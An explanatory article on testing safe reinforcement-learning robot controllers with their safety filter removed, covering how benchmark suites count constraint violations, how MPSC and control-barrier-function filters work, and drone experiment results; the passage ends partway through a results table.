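# Testing safe reinforcement-learning policies with the safety filter removed: how evaluation choices change the result

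## What filter-off evaluation is and what it tests

Filter-off evaluation tests what a robot's controller has learned about safety. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often train a controller together with a safety filter, a component that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the motors. After training, they remove the filter and count the controller's safety violations. A low count suggests that the controller learned to act safely, while a high count suggests that it learned the task but relied on the filter for safety. Either conclusion is reliable only if the test is set up well.

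### Episodes, rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each time step, the learner observes the state of its environment, such as a drone's position and speed. Its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, then picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state until the time limit or some other event ends it. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

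In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a simulated drone fly a figure of eight for five seconds at 50 steps a second. Each step earns a reward of up to 1 for staying close to the reference path, so the maximum return is 250. The path runs slightly outside the area where the drone may fly, so a drone that followed it perfectly would break its constraints on every lap.

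Safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps a second number, the cost, apart from the reward. The environment emits it at each step to signal a violated constraint, and benchmarks differ in what they count. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, give the general form with several costs. With a single cost the problem is

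$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $d$ is the cost limit, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Test results are usually undiscounted sums over an episode.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode. With $d = 1$, a policy can incur a cost of 100 in one of every hundred episodes and still satisfy the constraint, provided the other 99 incur none. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to this because they want the probability of ever reaching a failure state in a safety-critical system to be zero. Safety filters come from that stricter tradition, so a filter-off evaluation may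 well pair a filter built to allow no violations with a cost limit that allows some.

### Safety filters

*Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that watches an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when that is necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. In symbols, a filter is a map $\phi$ from the current state and the proposed action to the action that the system applies:

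$$u_t=\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

An intervention is a time step at which $u_t$ differs from $a_t$.

Projection filters search for the safe action nearest to the proposed one, so a robot about to clip an obstacle turns slightly. Switching filters let a safe action through and otherwise give control to a backup controller, which may simply brake. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), built for robots that compete in a touchdown game, combines the two methods. It searches for a nearby safe action for a fixed number of steps and uses a backup policy if it finds none.

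Avoiding a violation at the next step is not enough for safety, because a later violation may already be unavoidable. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres a second has not hit it yet, but cannot brake in time. Filters therefore use a subset $\Omega$ of the violation-free states, in which the system can remain forever without a failure. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it can lead to lies in $\Omega$. Oh and colleagues take the largest such set and call a filter perfect if, for every $s$ in $\Omega$, the applied action $\phi(s,a)$ is safe whatever $a$ is, and $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is already safe.

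### With and without the filter, in training and in testing

A researcher can train a policy with or without the safety filter, then test it with or without the filter. Each of the four combinations measures something different.

| | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the filter** | The effect of adding a filter to a finished policy | The unfiltered baseline: what ordinary training achieves |
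| **Trained with the filter** | Policy and filter as one system | Filter-off evaluation: the policy by itself |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried all four combinations of training and testing policies for a drone with and without the filter. Policies trained without the filter averaged a return of 222.1 when tested without it and 200.2 when tested with it. Policies trained with the filter, and with a penalty for each correction it made, averaged 31.2 without it and 214.1 with it. Training with the filter therefore gave a higher return only when the filter was also used in the test. No policy violated a constraint when tested with the filter, but every training method produced policies that violated constraints when tested without it.

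The zeros in the filter-on tests are very weak evidence about the policies. Suppose an episode starts in $\Omega$. Whatever action the policy proposes, a perfect filter applies a safe one, which by definition leads to another state in $\Omega$. By induction, the system never leaves $\Omega$. This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even for an untrained network that outputs noise or a policy designed to crash. Oh and colleagues state the result for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces.

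Their experiments with a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium support this. One of their filters looks ahead in simulation and allows an action only if the backup controller could still bring the car to a safe stop afterwards. With that filter, they recorded no violations during training on two tasks and five random seeds, even early on, when the policy had learned nothing. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in their runs without a filter. A violation in a filter-on test is therefore primarily evidence of a fault in the filter. But the violation count reflects both the filter and the policy, since a reckless policy will expose the filter's weak spots more often.

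Filter-on tests are appropriate for a system that will always run with its filter. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under a perfect filter, when run with that filter, earns as much as the best safe policy, and they advise deploying the two together. *Turning Safety into Competence* likewise keeps the training filter at deployment, so that the policy can learn to cooperate with it. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, adds no safety term to the task reward and evaluates the policy and filter together. These methods are not designed to produce a policy that is safe without a filter, so a bad filter-off result would not count against them.

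This objection is serious wherever the filter might be absent. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives a practical reason to remove it. For a team of robots, the filter has to solve one joint optimisation problem that needs every robot's state. With twenty robots, this takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of each control step. The filter is based on a control barrier function, a function of the state that stays non-negative as long as the system stays in its safe set.

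The researchers tested policies with the filter off in scenes with three robots and four obstacles. Collision rates differed widely, even though all the policies had trained with the same filter. With soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, every robot reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes contained a collision. An algorithm that learned only from the corrected actions reduced that to 8.0%. When the researchers also trained the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, they saw no collisions in 300 episodes, but a few robots never reached their goals.

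### Dependence

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call a policy dependent on the filter (which they term "run time assurance", or RTA) if it needs the filter to behave safely and successfully in deployment. They test this by freezing the policy and running it on the same task with and without the filter. The policy is dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly without the filter, and independent if they hold steady. In one of their spacecraft-docking settings, the success rate was 0.92 with the filter and 0.34 without.

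The definition sets no threshold for a significant drop. It also relies on the return, which works only if the return reflects safety. Their docking return does, because it subtracts points for flying too fast. The drone return used by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues does not account for violations. When they trained with a heavier penalty on corrections, the average return was 210.7 both with and without the filter, although the policies still violated constraints without it. Judged by return alone, these policies appear not to depend on the filter, so a test of dependence needs to count violations as well.

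A drop in performance when the filter is removed also doesn't show that training with the filter caused the drop. Hamilton and colleagues say that only policies trained with a filter can become dependent on one, but their appendix lists docking policies trained with soft actor-critic and no filter whose average return was −12.5 with the filter and −44.4 without it. Such a drop is expected, since almost any unsafe policy will look better when tested with a filter. To learn how the filter affected training, a researcher has to compare the filter-trained policy with a baseline trained without the filter, testing both without it.

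The two comparisons can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a filter-trained policy commits no violations per episode with its filter and 10 without it, while a baseline trained without a filter commits 40. The filter-trained policy is dependent on its filter by any reasonable threshold, but even without the filter it commits a quarter as many violations as the baseline.

### The software

Running all four combinations requires an environment that outputs costs, a learning algorithm and a filter. Three open-source packages supply most of this. Safety-Gymnasium is a suite of simulated environments in which robots drive to goals, push boxes or run, and incur costs for events such as entering hazard areas or hitting pillars. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) provides dozens of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, with code to train and evaluate them. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall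 and colleagues, 2021) provides cart-pole and quadrotor environments with known equations of motion and explicit constraints, along with ready-made controllers and safety filters. Known equations matter when building a filter. Safety-Gymnasium does not expose its robots' dynamics, so Oh and colleagues had to learn their backup controller and their estimate of the safe set from simulated experience.

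### A robot and a wall

For example, suppose a robot starts on a straight track, 5 metres from a wall. It can move at up to 1 metre a second, a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The robot is rewarded for progress towards the wall. If an action would bring it closer than 0.2 metres to the wall, the filter replaces that action with a command to stop.

Suppose training produces a policy that proposes full speed ahead in every state. In a filter-on test, the robot covers 4.8 metres in 48 steps, and the filter then stops it at each of the remaining 152. The cost is zero, however many episodes are run. More training of the same kind may not change the policy. At 0.2 metres from the wall, the proposals "forward" and "stop" lead to the same applied action, next state and reward, so the data provide no basis for preferring "stop". Gadipudi and colleagues call this action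 aliasing and trace the collisions of their soft actor-critic policies to it.

Without the filter, the robot reaches the wall at step 50. The episode's total cost is 151 if the environment adds 1 for every step in contact, but only 1 if the episode ends at first contact.

Another policy drives at full speed until it is 0.1 metres from the wall and then stops. With the filter on, the robot never gets closer than 0.2 metres, so the policy keeps proposing full speed there and the filter keeps stopping it. Its filter-on log is identical to the reckless policy's, with the same states, proposals, 152 interventions, return and zero cost, because the two policies differ only in what they do within 0.2 metres of the wall. With the filter removed, this robot halts after 49 steps and never touches the wall.

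## How the three benchmark suites count violations

In the wall example, the same crash produced a cost of 151 or 1, depending on whether the episode continued after first contact. Even when every episode has the same length, the count depends on how the software computes costs from the simulator's state and adds them up. These rules can affect whether a policy looks safe with the filter off, but they rarely matter with it on, because a working filter prevents almost all violations.

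### Costs in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium inherits some of its tasks from Safety Gym, a suite that OpenAI released in 2019, and it counts violations in much the same way. At each step, Safety Gym computes a separate cost for every kind of unsafe object in the scene and then combines these costs into one number. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two ways of doing this. If $c_{t,j}$ is the cost from source $j$ at step $t$, the combined cost is either a sum or an indicator:

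$$c_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_j c_{t,j}\qquad\text{or}\qquad c_t^{\text{ind}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } c_{t,j}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their benchmark environments use the indicator, so a robot that touches a fragile vase while inside a hazard area incurs a cost of 1 for that step, not 2.

Safety-Gymnasium has the same option, `constrain_indicator`, which is on by default. According to its *BaseTask* page, "all costs are either 1 or 0 for a given step" when the option is on. Taken literally, this applies to the total as well as the separate costs, so the total is capped at 1, as in Safety Gym. But code that applied the indicator to each source before adding the results would return 2 for the robot above. Any single-step cost above 1 in the log shows that an installation adds the separate costs. Users can also change the cost formula, so a published count is hard to interpret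 unless the researchers give their settings.

In the Goal tasks, a robot drives to a series of targets, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives a time limit of 1,000 steps. Because each step's cost is capped at 1, an episode's total cost lies between 0 and 1,000, and a cost limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

### What produces a cost

Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page covers fixed objects, and Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page covers objects that the robot can move. Between them they give these rules:

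| Object | What produces a cost |
|---|---|
| Hazard, a circular area on the ground | The robot is inside the circle |
| Pillar or fixed wall | The robot touches it |
| Wrong button, in the Button tasks | The robot touches it, except during a short period after it reaches the right button |
| Boundary wall, in the Circle tasks | The robot crosses it from the inside to the outside |
| Vase, at level 2 of the Goal tasks | The robot touches it or makes it move |

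Some of these rules leave out events that most people would call unsafe. Level 1 of the Goal tasks has eight hazards and one vase, but hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost, so a policy can hit it in every episode and still score zero. If the filter used in training also kept the robot away from the vase, removing the filter could cause many more collisions without changing the reported cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the vases add to the cost only when the robot touches them or while they are moving. The cost for displacement is off by default, so a vase that the robot has knocked out of place adds nothing once it comes to rest.

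The exemption for buttons lasts 10 steps, presumably because the robot cannot observe the buttons during that time. A policy that reaches 20 targets in an episode has up to 200 steps in which touching the wrong button doesn't count as a violation, while one that reaches 5 targets has at most 50. If a policy reaches targets faster without its filter, it gets more exempt steps, which slightly understates its residual violations.

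The documentation does not make fully clear whether a boundary wall violation is counted only when the robot crosses the wall or at every step it spends outside. A robot that leaves the permitted area and stays outside for 200 steps has a cost of 1 under the first rule and 200 under the second. Readers can check which rule applies in the per-step log, which will contain either a single 1 or a 1 for every step outside.

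Safety-Gymnasium also has velocity tasks, which reward running fast but limit speed. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues base the cost on the robot's speed in the plane, $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$. A speed is a violation only above a limit, so anyone reporting results from these tasks needs to state the limit and whether each step above it counts as 1 or in proportion to the excess speed.

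### Binary and graded costs

Before the indicator is applied, the cost of entering a hazard depends on how far in the robot goes. For a hazard with radius $r$ and weight $w$, a robot at distance $d\le r$ from the centre incurs

$$c=w\,(r-d).$$

In *engine.py*, the file that defines Safety Gym's environments, the default radius is 0.3 metres and the default weight is 1. With these values, the formula gives a cost of 0.01 for a robot one centimetre inside the edge and 0.3 for a robot at the centre, but the indicator turns both into 1.

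Researchers can turn the indicator off to keep this information, but the total then depends on the default scales of the different costs, which were not chosen to reflect how harmful the events are. Touching a pillar adds 1 to the cost at each step, more than three times the most that being in a hazard can add. A policy that hits fewer pillars but drives through more hazards would probably look safer on the graded total, even if it spent more time in violation.

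Combining graded costs with a threshold can cause another error. *Cost Functions*, a documentation page for a separate safe reinforcement-learning library, describes how some of the library's components count only costs above 0.5 as violations. If a researcher passed the graded hazard costs to one of these components, it would count no hazard violations, because those costs never exceed 0.3.

The form of the cost also affects what a policy learns. In *Autocost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that constrained reinforcement-learning methods fail to reach zero violations even with a cost limit of zero, and their analysis suggests that the cost function is part of the reason. Their method automatically searches for cost functions that work better in training, but a cost tuned for training shouldn't also serve as the measure in the test. Policies that learned from different costs can be compared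 fairly only if their violations are counted by the same rule.

### Cost rates and training logs

Ray and colleagues report the average cost per episode and also the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost}}{\text{total steps}}.$$

Multiplying the cost rate $\rho$ by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, so a rate of 0.045 in episodes of 1,000 steps means a cost of 45 per episode. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to the total cost partly because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They admit that it can hide instability, since a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

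The cost rate is calculated over all of training so that it counts every unsafe step the robot takes while it learns. For a policy trained with a safety filter, this rate mainly measures the effect of the filter, which prevented most violations. A filter-off evaluation should therefore calculate the cost rate over the test steps only.

OmniSafe takes its costs from the environment. Its *Safety Gymnasium Environment* page describes a step function that returns the cost separately from the reward. The episode cost is the sum of the step costs from one reset to the next. If the environment caps the cost at 1 per step, this sum is the number of unsafe steps. Otherwise, it mixes the same scales as the environment's costs.

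When an episode ends, OmniSafe automatically resets the environment, so the observation returned with the last step is the first observation of the next episode. The reward and cost still belong to the old episode. If a researcher uses the observations to calculate how deep the robot went into a hazard, the calculation for the last step will use the new starting position instead of the place where the robot stopped. Safety Gym requires every episode to start with zero cost, so the new position will look safe. The step function returns the correct final observation in its information dictionary.

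A similar mistake is to clear the running total before adding the last step's cost. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this misses at most one unsafe step. But if episodes end at the first violation, the last step is the only unsafe one, so every policy gets a perfect score.

Training logs also tend to average the episode cost over recent episodes. Ray and colleagues, for example, average the cost over the last five epochs of training to reduce noise when they calculate reference values for each environment. Averaging mixes the results of different policies, because the policy keeps changing during training. If the average covers 100 episodes, and the cost was 60 in each of the first 50 and 10 in each of the last 50, the log will show 35, although the current policy has a cost of 10. If the policy trained with a filter, the logged costs were also measured with the filter on. The logged value can't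 replace a separate test of the frozen policy, however short the averaging window is.

### Checking that the filter is really off

Some safe learning algorithms include a safety filter that changes the policy's actions. Depending on where the filter sits in the code, an evaluation script may load it along with the policy. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues describe a layer called the ActionWrapper, which turns the model's outputs into actions that the environment can interpret. This usually means something harmless, such as rescaling the numbers. But if a researcher puts a safety filter in that layer and evaluates the policy with the same wrappers, the filter is on during the test, even if the test is labeled in the script as an evaluation of the policy alone.

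The most reliable check is to log both the action the policy proposes and the action that reaches the simulator. Apart from rescaling, the two should be identical at every step of a filter-off evaluation. This takes a few lines of code and requires no knowledge of how the evaluator works.

Most of the algorithms that Ji and colleagues list in that paper change how a policy learns rather than correct its actions afterwards, so they have no filter to remove. Others are harder to classify. Some choose actions by planning ahead during the test, and removing the planner would leave a different decision-maker. Sauté reinforcement learning gives the policy an extra input that tracks its remaining safety budget. The policy observes this input, so it should stay when the filter is removed.

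### Constraints in safe-control-gym

safe-control-gym starts from the constraints that control engineers write down when they design a controller. Yuan and colleagues express each constraint as a function of the state $x$ and the input $u$, such as the force on a cart or the thrust of a drone's motors. The constraint holds if

$$c^{j}(x_i,u_i)\le 0\quad\text{at every step } i.$$

For instance, if a drone must stay below 1 metre, the function is $c=z-1$, where $z$ is the height in metres. A value of 0.02 means the drone is 2 centimetres too high. The environment evaluates the constraints at every step and returns the results in its information dictionary, where each constraint can keep its own value. A researcher who saves these values can later calculate a binary count, a graded count or any other summary.

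The values aren't always distances. The suite supports linear, bounded and quadratic constraints, and a quadratic version of the same rule might be $c=z^2-1$. At 2 centimetres above the limit, this gives 0.0404 instead of 0.02. Both functions identify the same violations, but their graded values are not comparable.

Safe-control-gym also uses the word "cost" differently. Its quadratic cost measures how far the system is from its target and how much control effort it uses, and the reinforcement-learning reward can be the negative of this cost. A high cost means poor tracking. Because this cost does not measure safety, it does not belong in the same column as a cost from Safety-Gymnasium.

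The condition above has to hold at every step, so a single unsafe step breaks it. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless plot the fraction of time in violation, which shows gradual improvement better than a pass-or-fail measure. Their plot compares several learning methods on the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, as the amount of training data grows. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a safety component reduced its violations with training, but did not match the methods that used a model of the system to handle the constraints.

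### Input constraints and clipping

Yuan and colleagues classify the constraints in Safety Gym as constraints on the state only, whereas safe-control-gym also allows constraints on the input. This creates a way for violations to disappear. A neural network can output any number, but a motor has a limited range, so simulation code often clips each proposed action $a$ to that range before applying it:

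$$u=\min\bigl(\max(a,u_{\min}),u_{\max}\bigr).$$

Suppose an input constraint limits a drone's thrust $u$ to 8 newtons, so that $c=u-8$, and the policy proposes 14 newtons. If the code clips the thrust to 8 newtons before checking the constraint, $c=0$ and there is no violation. If it checks the same 14-newton proposal before clipping, $c=6$. If it clips the proposal to the motor's maximum of 10 newtons and then checks, $c=2$.

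With the safety filter on, clipping seldom changes the input, because a filter that accounts for the input limits chooses an input within them. Without the filter, the policy's proposed inputs go directly to the clipping function, which is itself a simple projection filter and does part of what the safety filter did. A test that counts input violations after clipping therefore does not fully remove filtering.

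Policies can easily learn to propose inputs outside the range because clipping causes action aliasing, as the filter did at the wall. For example, clipping turns proposals of 9 and 14 newtons into the same 8-newton input.

Whether an out-of-range proposal matters when the motor never carries it out depends on what the limit represents. If 8 newtons is the most the motor can physically produce, clipping models the hardware accurately, and the motor is in no danger. The drone may still fail to turn or climb as sharply as the policy's proposals require, but any resulting crash will be counted as a state violation. If the real motor can exceed 8 newtons and the limit is there to prevent overheating, the clipped simulation hides a real violation. The best solution is to count out-of-range proposals separately and report whether anything could change them before they reached the motor during the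 test.

### One run, five counts

Suppose a robot runs a policy for 1,000 steps with the filter off. It enters a hazard three times, for 30, 10 and 5 steps. During the last 5 steps in the hazard, it also touches a vase, so it breaks two constraints at once.

Let $v_{t,j}$ be 1 if the policy breaks constraint $j$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v_t$ be 1 if it breaks any constraint at that step, with $v_0=0$. These are five reasonable ways of describing the run:

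| Count | Formula | Result | What it measures with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | $\sum_t v_t$ | 45 | How long the policy is in violation |
| Violations summed by constraint | $\sum_t\sum_j v_{t,j}$ | 50 | How much it violates all the constraints combined |
| Incursions | $\sum_t v_t(1-v_{t-1})$ | 3 | How often it goes from safe to unsafe |
| Episodes with a violation | $\max_t v_t$ | 1 | Whether it can finish an episode safely |
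| Share of time | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t v_t$ | 4.5% | How much of the run it spends in violation |

The choice of count can change which policy looks safer. Suppose a second policy enters a hazard once and stays for 60 steps. It has more unsafe steps than the first policy (60 against 45) but fewer incursions (1 against 3). The first policy is better if the hazard is a hot surface that damages the robot gradually, but the second is better if each entry sets off an alarm and stops a production line.

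Reporting both numbers helps for a filter-trained policy, because they can reveal different weaknesses. The number of incursions measures how well the policy avoids unsafe areas. The average length of an incursion, 15 steps for the first policy and 60 for the second, measures how quickly it gets out. A policy that the filter always kept out of hazards during training has had no practice at leaving one.

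Counting incursions needs an extra rule for robots that move back and forth across a boundary. If the robot left the hazard for one step in the middle of its 30-step incursion, the number of unsafe steps would fall from 45 to 44, but the number of incursions would rise from 3 to 4. A sensible solution is to count incursions only a few steps apart as one, provided that the researcher chooses the maximum gap before looking at the results.

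The sum by constraint depends on how finely the suite divides its constraints. Safety-Gymnasium has separate costs for touching a vase and for making it move. If the robot pushed the vase along during the last 5 steps and each of these costs counted as 1, the sum would be 55, even though the robot would have been in violation for the same number of steps. Keeping the constraints in separate columns avoids this problem and shows which constraint the policy violates without the filter.

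Counting episodes with any violation is the strictest approach, and it suits systems in which any violation is unacceptable. Gadipudi and colleagues reported collision rates of this kind. However, this method can give very different bad policies the same score. A policy that touches a hazard for one step in every episode scores 100%, and so does one that spends half of every episode in a hazard.

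The share of time spent in violation is the easiest number to compare between suites, because it does not depend on the length of the run. A share of 4.5% is 45 steps in a Goal episode and about 11 steps in a five-second drone flight with 50 steps a second. But if episodes can end early, the share has to be read together with the episode length, since a robot that crashes after 20 steps has little time for further violations.

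### What a per-step count misses

Simulators calculate motion many times for each action the policy takes. By default, Safety Gym runs 10 physics steps for each environment step. safe-control-gym can run 1,000 physics steps a second, or 20 for each action of a drone controlled 50 times a second. If the software checks for violations only at the end of each control step, it misses any violation that starts and ends within the step.

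For hazards, the error is tiny. A robot that moves at 2 metres a second travels 4 centimetres between checks at 50 checks a second. To cut across the edge of a hazard without being noticed, it has to spend less than 4 centimetres of its path inside. With a radius of 0.3 metres, such a path can go no deeper than

$$0.3-\sqrt{0.3^2-0.02^2}\approx 0.0007\ \text{metres},$$

or less than a millimetre.

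Collisions are a more serious problem, because a robot can hit a pillar and bounce off within a few milliseconds. If the contact lasts for 5 of the 20 physics steps and can begin at any point in the control step, a check at the end of the control step has only a 25% chance of finding it. On average, 100 such collisions would produce a count of 25, while a robot that leans gently against a pillar for 40 control steps has a count of 40. The policy that crashes at speed would then appear safer than the one that leans. Checking at every physics step, and marking the control step as unsafe if any check finds a violation, catches the brief contacts. The gentle robot would still have the higher count per collision, because this measure ignores how hard the robot hits.

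The binary count also omits the depth of each incursion. Suppose the three incursions in the 1,000-step run had average depths of 1, 2 and 20 centimetres. With a weight of 1 and distances in metres, the graded hazard costs are $30\times0.01=0.3$, $10\times0.02=0.2$ and $5\times0.2=1$. The last incursion accounts for two thirds of the graded cost but only 5 of the 45 unsafe steps. A researcher looking for where this policy most needed its filter would choose the long, shallow incursion at the start based on the binary count, but the short, deep one at the end based on the graded cost.

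## Filters in safe-control-gym and what their removal exposes

The effect of removing a policy's filter depends on what the filter was doing, and the two main filters in safe-control-gym work quite differently. Model predictive safety certification (MPSC) plans ahead and lets an action through only if a safe plan can follow it. A control barrier function (CBF) filter limits how fast the system can approach the edge of its safe set, without planning ahead.

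### Model predictive safety certification

MPSC adapts model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe the simplest version as the same planning problem with a different objective. The plan doesn't have to perform the task well, but it has to start as close as possible to the action the policy proposed. At each control step:

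1. The policy observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$.
2. The filter looks for a sequence of $H$ inputs and uses its model of the system to predict the states they would lead to.
3. Each predicted state has to satisfy the constraints with some room to spare. The real system will drift away from the prediction, but if the drift has a known bound, the real states stay within a band around the predicted ones, called a tube. Tightening the constraints by the width of the tube keeps the whole band safe.
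4. The last predicted state has to lie in the terminal safe set, where a simple, known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Without this condition, a plan could end a centimetre from a wall at full speed.
5. Of all the sequences that pass these checks, the filter chooses the one whose first input is closest to $a$.
6. The filter applies only that first input. At the next step it starts again from the newly measured state.

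In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \|u_0-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=s,\quad z_{i+1}=\bar f(z_i,u_i),\quad z_i\in\bar{\mathcal X}_i,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\quad z_H\in\mathcal X_{\text{term}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model, $z_i$ are the predicted states, $\bar{\mathcal X}_i$ are the tightened constraints, $\mathcal U$ is the set of inputs the system can carry out, and $\mathcal X_{\text{term}}$ is the terminal safe set. If a safe plan can begin with $a$ itself, the minimum is zero and the filter doesn't intervene. The unused part of the plan also matters for the guarantee. In a suitably designed filter, those remaining inputs, followed by the terminal controller, form a safe plan at the next step, so the filter always has at least one plan to fall back on.

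Suppose a drone is 0.5 metres from a position limit and flying towards it at 2 metres a second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the filter runs 50 times a second, and the margin for model error is 0.05 metres. The drone needs $2^2/(2\times5)=0.4$ metres to stop, which leaves 0.05 metres to spare after the margin. The policy proposes accelerating at 5 metres per second squared. One step later, the drone would be 0.459 metres from the limit at 2.1 metres a second and would need 0.491 metres, including the margin, to stop, so no safe plan can start with that acceleration. The filter instead applies the nearest acceleration that leaves enough room, about 1.2 metres per second squared. At the next step, the drone has to brake at full strength.

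MPSC therefore tends to act late. When Brunke and colleagues added it to a mediocre learned policy for the cart-pole, it made most of its corrections near the constraint boundary or near the edge of the region where it could still keep the system safe. The same policy broke the constraints without the filter, but it had also been trained without one, so the comparison can't show whether training with a filter makes a policy depend on it.

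### Control barrier functions

A CBF filter requires the rate of change of its barrier function $h(s)$ to satisfy

$$\dot h(s,u)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(s),$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The simplest form in Brunke and colleagues' survey has $\kappa=1$.) Far inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, $h=0$ and it may not fall at all.

For the robot driving towards a wall, a natural choice is $h=d-0.2$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall in metres. With $\kappa=1$ per second, the condition limits its speed to $d-0.2$ metres per second. A robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second therefore starts to slow down 1.2 metres from the wall. If the policy proposes full speed throughout, this filter intervenes at 161 of the 200 steps, while the filter that simply stopped the robot at 0.2 metres intervened at 152. Both counts come from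 the same policy, so a difference in intervention counts between two filters is weak evidence about the policies trained with them.

To find the smallest correction, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\bigl(f(s)+g(s)\,u\bigr)\ge-\kappa\,h(s),$$

where $f$ describes how the system moves by itself and $g$ how the input changes that motion. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve very quickly. There is only one input to find instead of a sequence of $H$.

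The choice of $\kappa$ matters a lot for the drone near its position limit. The drone's input is an acceleration, which has no immediate effect on distance, so the barrier $h=d-0.05-v^2/10$ has to include the stopping distance. In the example, $h=0.05$. With $\kappa=1$, the condition allows no acceleration above about −4.9 metres per second squared, which is almost full braking. With $\kappa=50$, it allows up to 1.25, close to what MPSC allowed. A policy trained behind the $\kappa=1$ filter will rarely be near a limit at speed, so it may do badly there once the filter is removed.

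### How the filters fail

MPSC needs a model, a bound on the model's error and a terminal safe set. If the bound is too small, the real system can leave the tube and break a constraint even though the filter approved every action. If it is too large, the tightened constraints may make every plan infeasible. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried random actions in random states and set the bound to the largest prediction error, 0.0205. On a real drone, the largest error was 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they used the mean plus three standard deviations. That bound, 0.0515, did not cover the largest errors they had measured.

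A CBF filter needs a barrier function and a model to calculate that function's rate of change. Suppose the barrier function is designed for a drone that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but a weak battery limits it to 4. At 2 metres per second, the filter requires only 0.45 metres of stopping room, including the margin. The drone needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it overshoots the limit by 5 centimetres. Brunke and colleagues similarly note that when a filter learns part of the model from data, any error in the estimated rate of change can cause it to allow unsafe inputs.

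Yuan and colleagues note that their CBF filter can handle constraints only if the barrier's safe set lies inside the set the constraints allow. Otherwise, the filter can work as designed while the environment records violations. A barrier designed without accounting for the motors' limits can also require more braking than the motors can deliver.

### The drone experiment

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues published the fullest filter-off results from safe-control-gym in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in January 2025. They used MPSC on a simulated Crazyflie, a small research drone, flying the five-second figure of eight. The drone's state has 12 numbers, which describe its position, its orientation and their rates of change. The policy sets the thrust of its four rotors. The drone had to stay within the position limits and keep its speed along each axis below 2 metres a second, its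 angles within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) and its rotation rates within 2 radians a second.

The policies learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The filter-trained policies differed from the plain ones in three ways:

- The filter corrected their actions during training.
- They lost reward for each correction, in proportion to its squared size: $r^{\alpha}=r-\alpha\|a-u\|^2$, where $u$ is the corrected action.
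- Their training episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan.

The researchers tried four values of $\alpha$. They also trained policies without any of the three changes, and gave some of these a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each step in violation. They trained each setting with five seeds and tested every policy from the same 100 starting states, all of which the filter had certified.

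| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, $\beta=0$ | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 82.8% |
| Plain, $\beta=0.01$ | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 78.0% |
| Plain, $\beta=0.1$ | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 67.0% |
| Plain, $\beta=1$ | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 74.5% |
| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 0.23% |
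| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 0.22% |
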